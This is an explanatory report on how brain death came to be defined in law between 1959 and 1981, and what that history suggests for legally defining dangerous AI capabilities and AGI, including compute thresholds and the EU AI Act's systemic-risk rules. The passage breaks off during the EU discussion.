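# What the history of defining brain death suggests for legally defining dangerous AI capabilities

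## Two definition problems: death on a ventilator and dangerous AI

Brain death is the condition of a person whose brain has permanently stopped working while a ventilator, a machine that pushes air into the lungs, keeps the heart beating. Doctors in much of the world treat that person as dead, and the person is legally dead under American statute and British case law. Few people die this way. *A lay summary of the Code of Practice* (Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, 2025) puts the number at about 1,500 a year in the UK, out of more than 600,000 deaths. Before ventilators spread in the 1950s, nobody had needed to settle whether such a person was dead. Between 1959 and 1981, doctors and lawyers turned their answer into medical tests and, in the United States, a model statute called the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA), but people still dispute whether that answer is right.

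Legislators and AI companies are now similarly trying to define in advance when an AI system is dangerous enough to trigger legal duties or extra safeguards, or general enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI). As with death, someone has to draw a line across what looks like a continuum, and specialists have to judge which systems have crossed it.

Hardly anyone seems to have written about what the history of defining brain death suggests for defining dangerous AI. The nearest thing to a published comparison is a remark in a 2026 paper on legal personhood for AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* notes that states have had to devise procedures for brain-dead humans, fetuses and animals, and warns that these cases differ from AI in important ways. The paper is about which AI systems might deserve legal rights, and a system could be very dangerous without coming close to deserving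 them. The parallels in this report are therefore inferences from the record of each case, except where a named source draws them.

### How the ventilator separated heartbeat from brain

For centuries, anyone checking whether a person had died felt for a pulse, listened for breathing and looked at the pupils. These signs of life disappeared at about the same time. *Defining Death* (1981), a report by the President's Commission, a US government advisory body on medical ethics, explains why. Breathing depends on the brainstem, the lower part of the brain, where centers send impulses to the diaphragm and the muscles between the ribs. If an injury destroys those centers, breathing stops, and the heart soon runs out of oxygen and stops too.

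The heart, however, generates its own rhythm, and the brain only adjusts the rate and force. If a ventilator supplies oxygen, the heart can keep beating after the brain has stopped working. Typically, a head injury or a hemorrhage makes the brain swell inside the closed skull until the pressure exceeds the blood pressure and blood can no longer get in. After 10 to 15 minutes without blood, the whole brain, including the brainstem, stops working, but a patient on a ventilator still has a pulse and warm skin.

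The cerebrum, often called the higher brain, sits above the brainstem and has the main role in thought, memory, feeling and awareness. Its outer layer is the cortex. The brainstem runs breathing, swallowing and the cycle of sleep and waking. The functions of the two regions are not fully separate, because the brainstem also keeps the cortex active. The President's Commission noted that consciousness probably arises from the cortex and the brainstem working together.

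The brainstem is also hardier than the cortex. Four to six minutes without blood typically ruins the cortex permanently, but the brainstem may survive. If it does, the patient is left in a vegetative state, which doctors now prefer to call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Patients in this state open their eyes, sleep and wake, and often breathe unaided, but show no sign of awareness. The Commission mentioned one woman who lived this way for 37 years.

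According to the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, coma without brain death usually involves damage outside the brainstem, so the patient keeps some reflexes, such as blinking and coughing, can still breathe, and may wake up. Patients in a coma or a vegetative state are alive in law and in medicine. Much of the public confuses these categories. *What Does the Public Need to Know About Brain Death?* (Busl, 2020) cites a survey of Ohio residents in which over 98% had heard of brain death, but only a third thought a brain-dead person was legally dead, and over half classed coma as death.

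### Three standards

Under the whole-brain standard, the American legal criterion, a person is dead once all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem, have irreversibly ceased. Someone who retains any brainstem function is alive by this standard, however badly the cortex is damaged.

Britain uses the brainstem standard. A person is dead once the brainstem has permanently stopped functioning, because the capacity for consciousness and the ability to breathe are lost with it. Remaining activity elsewhere in the brain does not rule out the diagnosis.

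The higher-brain standard defines death as the irreversible loss of the capacity for consciousness. Under this standard, a patient who will never regain awareness would count as dead even if they still breathe without help.

The higher-brain standard has plenty of support among philosophers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death* reports that no country has made it law and that no validated test for it exists. The whole-brain and brainstem standards differ less in practice than their names suggest, because doctors use the same clinical tests for both. In *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, the neurologist James Bernat (2023) wrote that the two standards give nearly identical results. The exceptions are rare cases in which the brainstem is destroyed but the hemispheres above it are spared.

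The American statute uses the word "irreversible", but the Academy's full guidance, *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death* (2025), now uses "permanent" instead. Permanent loss is easier to establish, because it requires only that the loss will not reverse on its own and that nobody is going to reverse it, whereas an irreversible loss is one that nobody could reverse.

### Concept, criterion and test

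Much confusion about death comes from mixing up three questions that *On the definition and criterion of death* (Bernat, Culver and Gert, 1981) separates.

1. What is death? Their answer, the *concept*, was the permanent cessation of functioning of the organism as a whole.
2. What general standard marks it? Their *criterion* was the total and irreversible loss of functioning of the whole brain.
3. How does anyone show that a patient meets the criterion? These are the *tests*. For a patient on a ventilator they required validated tests of brain function. For nearly everybody else, the permanent loss of heartbeat and breathing was enough.

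Bernat explains the "organism as a whole" as the functions that arise from the parts working together and that belong to no single part. The phrase does not mean every part of the organism, so a kidney can outlive the organism it came from. One attraction of the concept is that it also covers animals. In a follow-up article, *Defining Death in Theory and Practice*, Bernat, Culver and Gert pointed out that "died" means the same thing whether we are speaking of Mr. Jones or of a dog.

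Their division also assigned each level to a field. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the concept is mainly a job for philosophy, the criterion is for law and medicine together, and the tests are for medicine alone. In 1972, the legal scholar Alexander Capron and the bioethicist Leon Kass had proposed four levels rather than three, with two layers of standards between the concept and the tests.

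Bernat and colleagues distinguished a criterion of death from a test for it. A criterion has to be both necessary and sufficient, so that everyone who meets it is dead and no one else is. A test only has to be a reliable way of finding out whether someone is dead. In their example, you can tell that a person flattened by a steamroller is dead without considering the brain, but being flat is not part of what death is. On this ground they objected to the UDDA, which lists loss of circulation and breathing alongside loss of brain function as if the two had equal standing.

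They also explained why a word as old as "dead" suddenly needed defining, using an example from the philosopher William James. A hunter circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. Whether the hunter has gone around the squirrel depends on the sense of "going around", since he has been north, west, south and east of it but never behind it. Ordinary usage doesn't settle which sense is right, because both usually apply at once. The senses of "dead" also applied together until ventilators produced patients with some of the usual signs of death but not others. Unlike James, though, they thought one sense of the word was plainly closer to what people had always meant.

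### Capability thresholds, compute thresholds and AGI

A law on death can apply after the event, but a law on dangerous AI would come too late if it covered only systems that had already caused a catastrophe. Its drafters therefore need to identify a feature that makes a catastrophe possible.

One candidate is a *capability threshold*, a stated ability that triggers duties or safeguards once a system has it. The ability might be breaking into well-defended computer networks or guiding someone through making a weapon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that several leading developers tie their stricter safeguards to specific abilities like these rather than to general intelligence.

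Another is a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a duty or presumption applies. Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Some American rules use a figure of 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, while 100,000 such chips running at full efficiency would need about 12 days.

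The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, 10^25, above which regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes that number as a first approximation of high capability. Legislators expected to adjust it over time and supplement it with benchmarks.

A developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model, but the count measures what went into the model, not what it can do. Under the strict rule of Bernat and colleagues, compute could not be a criterion of danger, since a model might be dangerous below the threshold or harmless above it. Compute is a *proxy*, an easily measured substitute for the danger the law is meant to address. A rule based on a proxy need not be a bad one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* keeps such thresholds as a supplementary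 policy heuristic, which seems about right.

AGI is the hardest of the three terms to define. Roughly, it means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compared nine prominent definitions and found gaps in all of them. Defining AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do leaves open which tasks and which people. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." That suggests a way to measure AGI, but some signs of intelligence have no clear price, and a capable system may earn nothing because the law keeps it off the market.

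Morris and colleagues proposed a series of levels instead of a single threshold. The levels grade systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. A "Competent AGI", for instance, must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. They placed the chatbots of September 2023 one level lower, at "Emerging". Theirs was one of many proposals. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* reviews 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI.

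More evidence about what AI can do may not end the argument. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the 2023 dispute over whether one of the most capable AI models of the time showed "sparks" of general intelligence. People largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as a sign of general intelligence. In arguments over brain death, too, both sides often accept the results of the scan and the examination but disagree about whether the patient is dead.

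In people, the abilities that make up general competence tend to come together, so nobody had to say which of them the phrase required. But an AI system can be exceptional at one ability and poor at a closely related one. It can also be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity while falling well short of AGI on any definition, so the threshold for danger is separate from the threshold for AGI.

### One example side by side

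The three levels apply fairly naturally to AI. The AI column below is an illustration and covers only one way a system could be dangerous.

| Level | Death | Dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Loss of the organism as a whole | Capacity to enable mass harm |
| Criterion | Irreversible loss of all brain function | Substantial help to a novice making a biological weapon |
| Test | Bedside examination | Controlled trial or benchmark |

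Unlike "organism as a whole," the concept of "mass harm" raises the question of how many deaths or how much economic damage qualifies. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) points out that whoever sets the threshold influences which systems face strict rules, and that a company could argue for a higher death threshold to land in a lower risk class.

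Loss of all brain function is supposed to be both necessary and sufficient for death. The ability to help build a biological weapon could at most be sufficient for calling an AI model dangerous, because a model without that ability might still be able to disable a power grid. A law on dangerous AI will therefore probably need a list of criteria, and somebody will have to keep it up to date.

Doctors first establish what injured the brain, and rule out drugs and low body temperature, which can mimic the loss of brain function. They shine a light into the eyes and check for blinking, coughing and gagging. They then test breathing by raising the patient's oxygen level to protect any brain cells that may still be alive, disconnecting the ventilator, and watching for a breath as carbon dioxide builds up. Rising carbon dioxide normally drives a person to breathe. In the UK, two doctors perform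 the whole set of tests twice. An arm or leg may move during the tests because the spinal cord has its own reflexes, but this movement does not count as a sign of brain function.

In a controlled trial of an AI model, researchers could recruit people with no laboratory training and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups may use the internet, but only one may use the model. Everyone attempts harmless tasks that require the same skills as making a weapon, and the researchers compare how far each group gets. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, is quicker and cheaper, but it measures the criterion less directly. A model can answer questions about a laboratory procedure correctly and still be of little use to a beginner whose cultures keep dying. Morris and colleagues say more generally that measures which are easy to automate may miss the skills people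 care about.

Doctors declare a patient dead, and testers declare an AI model safe, after looking for a response and not finding one. A doctor has a short list of reflexes to test and a good idea of what else could explain a missing response. An AI tester faces so many possible inputs and uses that, as *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* notes, nobody can test them all. In both cases the serious mistake is to conclude that something is absent when it is present, but the incentives differ. Doctors fear that mistake above all, so when in doubt they leave the patient on the ventilator. An AI company that tests its own model has a product to sell, which gives it a reason to hope that the test finds nothing.

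## How brain death became law, 1959 to 1981

Bernat, Culver and Gert put the concept of death first, then the criterion, then the tests. Historically, the order was closer to the reverse. A neurologist published a set of tests in 1963, a Harvard committee proposed very similar tests as a new criterion in 1968, and Kansas wrote brain death into a statute in 1970. By the time the President's Commission published its case for the concept in 1981, 27 states had such statutes.

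### Beyond coma

In 1959 the French doctors Mollaret and Goulon described patients on ventilators in a coma deeper than any that had a medical name. These patients had no reflexes, could not breathe unaided and showed no electrical brain activity on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording taken from the scalp. The doctors called the condition *coma dépassé*, "beyond coma". *Defining Death* reports that autopsies of such patients found extensive destruction of the brain.

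Mollaret and Goulon would not call *coma dépassé* death. They asked whether doctors had the right to stop treatment by "using criteria that pretend to know the boundary between life and death" (quoted in De Georgia, 2014, *History of brain death as death*). Their patients' hearts all stopped within days, so the condition was a very reliable sign that someone was going to die. Two other French neurologists, Wertheimer and Jouvet, went further the same year and wrote of the "death of the nervous system".

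Robert Schwab, a neurologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, had already acted on the bolder view. In 1954 he and his colleagues examined a ventilated patient with a massive brain hemorrhage, found no reflexes, spontaneous breathing or EEG activity, and pronounced the patient dead while the heart was still beating. In 1963 Schwab proposed those three findings as standard criteria. By 1968 he had followed 90 patients who met them. None survived, and the autopsies showed widespread dead tissue in the brain.

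A larger American study in the 1970s followed 187 patients who were in a coma, could not breathe on their own and had a flat EEG. The hearts of 185 stopped. The two survivors were found to have drug intoxication. Results like these are strong evidence that the tests predict death, but they don't establish whether a patient who meets their criteria is already dead or only certain to die soon, the question on which Mollaret and Goulon had hesitated.

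### Hearts and donors

Transplant surgeons also had an interest in how death was defined. Organs deteriorate quickly once blood stops flowing, so the ideal donor is someone who has died but whose heart is still beating. Joseph Murray, a Boston surgeon, had transplanted a kidney between identical twins in 1954 and one from a dead donor in 1962. At a London symposium in 1966, Guy Alexandre, a Belgian surgeon who had trained under Murray, said he had declared patients dead by criteria close to Schwab's and then taken their organs. Some colleagues admired this and others thought it ethically suspect.

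Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in South Africa on December 3, 1967. The donor was a young woman with a lethal head injury, but Barnard did not rely on brain death. *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation* reports that his team stopped the ventilator, let her heart stop, and waited until it had shown no electrical activity for five minutes before a medical examiner pronounced her dead. Three days later in New York, Adrian Kantrowitz gave a 19-day-old baby the heart of a newborn with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain never forms. *Challenges to overcome obstacles for pediatric donor heart availability* reports that the recipient lived for six and a half hours.

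In May 1968, surgeons at the Medical College of Virginia took the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had suffered a brain hemorrhage in a fall. He had been in the hospital for about twenty hours, and his family had not consented. *Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) calls the resulting lawsuit, *Tucker v. Lower*, the first significant American legal case on brain death. The doctors won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was dead before they operated, although no American law recognized brain death at the time of the operation.

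### The Harvard report

The Harvard committee began with Henry Beecher, the head of anesthesiology at Massachusetts General, who had written about the need to protect patients in medical research. Its 13 members were ten doctors, a lawyer, a historian of science and a theologian. The doctors included Schwab and Murray.

*A Definition of Irreversible Coma*, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in August 1968, gave two reasons for a new criterion of death. First, intensive care was keeping patients' hearts beating after their brains were damaged beyond repair, which placed a great burden on the patients, their families, and other people who needed the beds. Second, "obsolete criteria" for death could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplant.

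The committee then listed the signs of a permanently nonfunctioning brain:

1. The patient is unaware and unresponsive, with "not even a groan" when doctors cause intense pain.
2. The patient doesn't move or breathe unaided. Doctors watch for at least an hour, and turn the ventilator off for three minutes to look for any effort to breathe.
3. There are no reflexes. The pupils stay wide in bright light, for instance, and the eyes stay still when someone puts ice water in the ear.
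4. The EEG is flat for at least ten minutes. This was confirmation, for use where a machine was available.

Doctors had to repeat all the tests at least 24 hours later. They also had to rule out a body temperature below 90°F (32.2°C) and drugs that depress the nervous system, such as barbiturates.

The President's Commission later corrected some of this. It pointed out that spinal cord reflexes often persist or return after the brain has stopped working, that nobody can test awareness in a body that doesn't respond, and that many hearts fail before the 24 hours are up. It also objected to the name, since coma is a condition of the living. But as of 1981, nobody who met the tests was known to have recovered any brain function.

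The committee's legal advice has held up less well. It discussed a 1958 case in which a car crash in Arkansas had killed a husband at the scene and left his wife unconscious for 17 days before she died. Someone with a stake in the outcome argued that the two had died at the same moment, because neither regained consciousness. The state's supreme court refused to hear evidence for this, observing that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead." The committee nevertheless saw no need for a statute. It considered whether a patient met the criteria to be "solely a medical issue", and reasoned that courts treated death as a fact for doctors to determine, so the law could follow if doctors changed their criteria.

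The committee recommended that a doctor declare death before turning off the ventilator, since under existing law the reverse order would mean disconnecting a living person. It also wanted doctors with no part in any later transplant to make both decisions, to avoid "any appearance of self-interest". A similar separation would be an obvious request when AI companies test their own models.

### Organs or intensive care?

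People still argue about whether the committee redefined death to obtain organs. *Brain-Dead Patients are not Cadavers*, which urges Muslim communities to revise the definition of death, treats brain death as a means of increasing the organ supply. But it acknowledges that the neurologist Eelco Wijdicks studied the committee's documents and concluded that transplantation was not the main motive.

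In the Harvard Gazette interview *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog describes the doubts over whether heart donors were dead and says Beecher approached the dean of the medical school in early 1968, just after the first heart transplants. But De Georgia, working from letters and drafts, found that Beecher had written to the dean in September 1967, three months before Barnard's first heart transplant, to ask for a meeting about "ethical problems created by the hopelessly unconscious patient". The dean sent the committee invitations in January 1968.

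De Georgia concludes that transplantation benefited from the new definition but was not a main reason for it. Schwab had been working on the problem since the early 1950s as a question about coma and the end of life. In a lecture three days after Barnard's operation, Beecher called for caution and described transplantation as experimental. He thought futile treatment violated a patient's right to be let alone.

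Doctors also faced a legal problem unrelated to organs. Clinton explains that in the late 1960s American doctors had no generally accepted way to take a living comatose patient off a ventilator. This problem did not arise if the patient was already dead. The *Quinlan* case, which let a family member make that decision for a living patient, did not come until 1976.

Murray's letters support both readings. He told Beecher that the dying patient and the need for organs were "distinct and unrelated" problems. In the next paragraph he asked whether society could accept losing the organs it was burying while patients in every Boston hospital were waiting for kidneys.

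The September letter is good evidence that heart transplants did not start the process. It is weaker evidence about transplantation in general, because kidney transplants were well under way by then and Alexandre had already used brain criteria to obtain organs. *Defining Death* gives another reason to doubt that brain death was defined to obtain organs, since only six of the 36 patients declared dead by brain criteria in its hospital survey became donors. But the survey shows how hospitals used brain death around 1980, which is little evidence of what anyone intended in 1968. The most plausible account is that intensive care created the problem and was the source of most of the thinking about it, while transplantation made it urgent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise lists medical costs, futile treatment and transplantation together as motives.

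The drafts also show that the members disagreed about whether they were defining death. Schwab urged Beecher not to define it: "Concentrate on agreement as to what constitutes irreversible coma." Murray crossed out "irreversible coma" on his copy and wrote in "death". Beecher wavered, and at one point thought that changing the moment of death was not yet legally possible.

The committee never quite resolved it. The main title of its published report refers to irreversible coma, and brain death appears only in the subtitle. The committee wrote that an organ that has lost all possibility of functioning is "for all practical purposes dead". *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* accepts that statement about organs but objects that the committee should have explained why losing one organ amounts to the death of the whole organism. That objection seems right, because the committee produced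 a workable set of tests without giving a reason to believe they were tests for death.

### Kansas and the two deaths

Beecher still opposed legislation. In 1970 he argued that medicine was changing too fast for it, and he feared the "crippling power of the courts". Kansas passed the first brain death statute that year. A Kansas court had recently reaffirmed that death required all vital functions to stop, even those maintained artificially, and the transplant program at the University of Kansas Medical Center asked for a law to protect its doctors. Transplantation therefore led to the first statute, whatever the Harvard committee's motives had been.

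The statute defined death in two ways. Under the first definition, a person was dead when breathing and heartbeat had stopped and a doctor considered resuscitation hopeless. Under the second, a person was dead when the brain had no spontaneous function and further attempts at resuscitation or support appeared bound to fail. Doctors had to pronounce death before they stopped the ventilator or removed any vital organ.

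Clinton reports that Don Harper Mills, a scholar of law and medicine, praised the Kansas legislators for not simply trusting the courts to accept medical opinion, while the lawyer Ian Kennedy thought flexibility mattered more in such a fast-moving field. Kennedy also disliked the statute's double definition and its focus on transplants, and Alexander Capron and Leon Kass made similar complaints in 1972. The statute didn't explain how its two definitions were related, and it mentioned transplantation only with the second, so Kansas seemed to have one standard of death for most people and an easier one to meet for organ donors.

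The wording could also be misread in cases with no donor. *Defining Death* describes a hypothetical patient with some remaining brain function and repeated, apparently terminal failures of breathing. A doctor who considered resuscitation hopeless might read the first paragraph as permission to declare that patient dead. Maryland, New Mexico and Virginia adopted versions of the Kansas law anyway. Jurors in a 1979 Maryland criminal case could not reach a verdict because they found the statute unclear.

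Connecticut went further and put its definition in its organ donation law. In February 1981, doctors there found that Melanie Bacchiochi had irreversibly lost all brain function. Her doctor would not disconnect the ventilator, because the statute applied only to transplantation and she was not a donor. Fred Fabro, who described the case in a medical journal, wrote, "Dead for transplantation, but not dead otherwise!" A judge declined to update the common law but informally assured the doctors that they would not be liable.

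### Too many model laws

Capron and Kass had responded to the Kansas law with a model statute that set a general standard and left the tests to doctors. Three national bodies followed with competing texts: the American Bar Association (ABA) in 1975, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws in 1978, and the American Medical Association (AMA) in 1979. The Commissioners, now called the Uniform Law Commission, draft model statutes that they hope every state will pass. Several states wrote their own versions instead.

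| Text | Grounds for declaring death | Medical yardstick | States by mid-1981 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas (1970) | Two separate definitions, heart-lung and brain | "Ordinary standards" | Kansas and three others |
| Capron and Kass (1972) | Heart-lung, with brain as the fallback when a machine hides the answer | "Ordinary standards" | Seven |
| ABA (1975) | Brain only | "Usual and customary standards" | Five |
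| Commissioners (1978) | Brain only, naming the brainstem | "Reasonable medical standards" | Nevada, and West Virginia in part |
| AMA (1979) | Either, with protection from liability | "Accepted medical standards" | None |
| UDDA (1980) | Either | "Accepted medical standards" | Colorado and Idaho |

Most people die without a ventilator, and a doctor declares them dead because their heart and breathing have stopped. The ABA's brain-only model didn't mention this. California and some other states filled the gap by referring to "other usual and customary procedures". The President's Commission complained that this brought back two unrelated kinds of death and left one of them undefined.

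According to the Commission, the statutes all seemed to have the same intent, which made their differences harder to explain. Legislators had to choose among several model statutes whose supporters criticized one another's wording, and they became wary of all of them. In principle, a patient taken across a state line by ambulance might be legally alive in the first state and legally dead in the second.

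### The Uniform Determination of Death Act

Congress had instructed the President's Commission to study the definition of death and whether a uniform law was advisable. In May 1980 its executive director, Alexander Capron, met representatives of the three national bodies, and together they wrote the UDDA. The Uniform Law Commissioners approved it that summer, the AMA in October and the ABA in February 1981, each replacing its own earlier model. The President's Commission formally approved the act, along with its report, on July 9, 1981.

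The operative part is two sentences long. An individual "is dead" if circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if the same is true of "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". A doctor must decide this "in accordance with accepted medical standards".

The drafters chose these words with some care:

- **"All functions of the entire brain"** excludes patients in a vegetative state. The drafters knew that adding "including the brain stem" was redundant and wanted the emphasis.
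- **"Functions"** excludes stray electrical or chemical activity in groups of cells. It also means that doctors need not wait for the brain to be physically destroyed, as some critics wanted.
- **"Irreversible"** moves with medicine. Many people whom doctors declared dead of heart failure in the 1930s would not have met the standard in a hospital of 1981.
- **"Accepted"** replaced the "reasonable" of 1978, because a jury might find a standard medical practice unreasonable and hold a doctor liable for following it.
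- **"Is dead"** replaced "shall be considered dead", which might suggest that the person was not really dead.

The last change reflects the Commission's aim, throughout the report, of writing a statute that matched what people mean by death. The Commission said the statute must not be "a mere legal fiction", meaning something the law treats as true for a purpose though it is false or unproven. For the same reason, it rejected a conscience clause that would have let people choose their own standard. Families and clergy could decide what to do after a declaration of death, but the patient's legal status affected too many others to be a personal choice.

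### The brain as integrator

The Commission needed a reason to think that a body with a heartbeat could be dead, because without one the statute would be only a legal fiction. It argued that a living body organizes and regulates itself, and that the brain makes this possible.

It presented the argument in two versions. In the first, life is the integrated working of the major organ systems, and the heart, lungs and brain form a triangle with the brain at the top. Pulse and breathing are only a "window" onto that integration, and when a ventilator makes them unreliable signs of it, doctors need brain tests instead. In the second, the brain regulates the whole organism, and heartbeat and breathing matter only as signs that the brain is working.

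The Commission raised some good objections to its own view, including that a body also needs its liver and skin. It conceded that singling out the brain was a choice, but argued that the brain regulates the other systems and that its loss is immediately devastating to the organism as a whole.

A harder objection is that even if life consists of the body working as an integrated whole, it can continue after the brain has stopped functioning. With enough intensive care, some patients without brain function keep a steady temperature and blood pressure, metabolize food and dispose of waste. The machines and drugs may be doing the work of the lower brain, as a pump does the work of the heart during surgery. In that case the patient is dying but still alive.

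The Commission replied that a ventilator replaces the work of the chest muscles and diaphragm but not the brainstem's many other functions. It compared the patient to a decapitated body in which someone had stopped the bleeding and kept the lungs moving. Few people would call that body alive, however well its parts were working. Patients with an intact brainstem, by contrast, can yawn, follow a light with their eyes and react to pain.

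The comparison is effective only if the reader already agrees about the headless body. The Commission admitted that it was "not easy to discern precisely" what made one kind of patient alive and the other not. It eventually described death as the loss of a cluster of abilities, none of them decisive alone. It was also somewhat reassured that hearts in adults without brain function usually stopped within two to ten days, though there were serious exceptions in later cases.

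The Commission rejected the higher-brain standard more confidently. Karen Ann Quinlan, the subject of the 1976 case, had been breathing on her own in a vegetative state for five years, and the higher-brain standard would have classified her as dead. Philosophers did not agree on what makes someone a person, and doctors could not reliably test for the permanent loss of consciousness alone. The Commission preferred the smallest change that would deal with patients on ventilators. In its survey of four acute care hospitals, only about 8 percent of the patients who died could have met the brain standard before their hearts stopped.

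### An agreement with a gap in it

The UDDA joins its two standards, brain and heart-lung, with "or". The text doesn't specify whether they are two kinds of death, two signs of one death, or whether one is a sign of the other. Clinton argues that the drafters left this open deliberately because they wanted a law that every state would pass, and that they won broad support by avoiding the philosophical question.

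Much of her evidence is the Commission's own reasoning. Daniel Wikler, one of its philosophical witnesses, had suggested that people might agree on a policy without agreeing on the concept. The Commission took much the same view, writing that philosophical refinement "beyond a certain point may not be necessary" and warning of "arcane philosophical paths". It also considered a clearer alternative from the Law Reform Commission of Canada, which proposed to define death as the loss of brain function and let doctors infer this from a prolonged absence of heartbeat and breathing. The President's Commission found this "conceptually acceptable" but thought it broke with tradition unnecessarily, since most people simply see that someone without circulation is dead.

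In 1982 Bernat, Culver and Gert published a proposal much like the Canadian one. They held that all death was brain death, and that a stopped heart was evidence of it when no machine was involved. They accepted that the UDDA would work in most cases, but insisted that a standard of death "must be adequate in all cases, not merely the overwhelming number".

The difficulty arises with a patient whose own heart has irreversibly stopped but whose brain still works because a machine circulates the blood. The Commission explained in its report that the first standard applies when breathing and blood flow have ceased and "cannot be restored or replaced", so this patient would be alive. The statute doesn't include the words "or replaced", but anyone who thinks all death is brain death would consider the patient alive without them.

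The Commission did say how the two standards were related, calling them windows on one phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that supporters of this view tend not to explain what the phenomenon is. So Clinton's finding holds for the statute and, to a lesser degree, for the reasoning behind it.

The compromise helped get the law passed. Clinton counts 37 states with the UDDA. Pope, in *Brain Death Statutes*, reports the Uniform Law Commission's figure of 40 out of 56 American jurisdictions, with substantially similar rules in the other 16. Clinton thinks the unresolved disagreement helps to explain why an attempt to revise the act failed between 2020 and 2023. Nobody can know whether a more explicit text would have passed in 1980, but few states had adopted the brain-only models. If AI legislation follows the same course, legislators may agree on a threshold without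 agreeing on what makes a system dangerous, and then have to argue about that when an unusual system appears.

### Britain without a statute

Britain recognized brain death without Parliament defining death, which was roughly the route the Harvard committee had recommended to Americans. In 1976 the Conference of Medical Royal Colleges, which represents the medical specialties, published criteria for diagnosing brain death. In a second memorandum in 1979, the Conference held that death had occurred once all functions of the brain had "permanently and irreversibly ceased". The government's health departments accepted the colleges' views in a code of practice on removing organs.

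The colleges also took a different medical approach, concentrating on the brainstem and doing without the EEG. *Defining Death* describes the British view as closer to a prognosis, a judgment that the patient has passed a "point of no return", while American doctors tried to show that every brain function had already stopped. They also trusted brainstem tests less and supported using EEGs or blood-flow tests as confirmation. The British neurologist Christopher Pallis replied by citing American findings that patients who met the bedside criteria but still had some EEG activity appeared to have an equally hopeless outlook. De Georgia notes the awkward result that such a patient could be considered dead in Britain but alive in the United States.

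Without a statute, British judges had to deal with the question as cases arose. In *Malcherek and Steel* (1981), two men accused of murder disputed whether their victims had died, and Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, remarked on "the blurring of many of the conventional and traditional concepts of death". The legal scholar P. D. G. Skegg had called for a statute in 1976 because he expected doctors and the public to keep disagreeing and did not think judges or juries should have to settle the matter.

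American drafters shared that distrust of case-by-case law. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, who led the recent effort to revise the UDDA, write in *By Statute or by Common Law?* (2024) that the act's drafters meant to avoid the vagaries of the common law. The President's Commission had argued that courts must wait for a dispute to reach them, hear only the evidence the two sides bring, and often confine their rulings to the facts of the case. The results could also differ across the fifty states. Britain had far fewer jurisdictions to reconcile and a single set of medical colleges that the government was willing to follow, so it had less need of a statute to keep medical practice consistent.

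## How laws, companies and contracts define dangerous or general AI

In 1981 American doctors worked under half a dozen different definitions of death, depending on the state. AI developers now face a similar patchwork. The European Union, California and New York have each put a definition into law, members of Congress have proposed others, and the leading companies have written their own. For several years, a great deal of money also depended on the meaning of "AGI" in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft.

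Nearly all the legal definitions start with the amount of computation used to train a model. They differ on what a developer must do once a model exceeds the threshold, and on whether the developer may argue that the model doesn't belong in the regulated category.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the consolidated text on the EU's AI Act Service Desk, places a model in that category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

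*Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model that was among the best in 2024 could later fall below the standard while still being able to do everything it did before, which makes the comparison a strange one if the worry is that a model could help someone make a weapon. The reach of the word "irreversible" in the UDDA also changes as technology improves, but that change depends on what doctors could do for the particular patient, whereas the European standard depends on what other models can do.

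A developer may contest the presumption, because computation only approximates what a model can do. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models explains how. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. In the notice, it may argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones and should not count as a systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

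The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold after weighing seven criteria in Annex XIII. Three concern how a developer built the model: the number of parameters, the training data and the computation used. Two more are the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as biological sequences, and its performance on benchmarks, including how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. The last two are the number of registered end users and the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access.

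A fairly ordinary model might therefore qualify because so many businesses depend on it. That makes sense if the fear is that one fault will spread through thousands of companies, but "systemic risk" also covers the separate fear about weapons.

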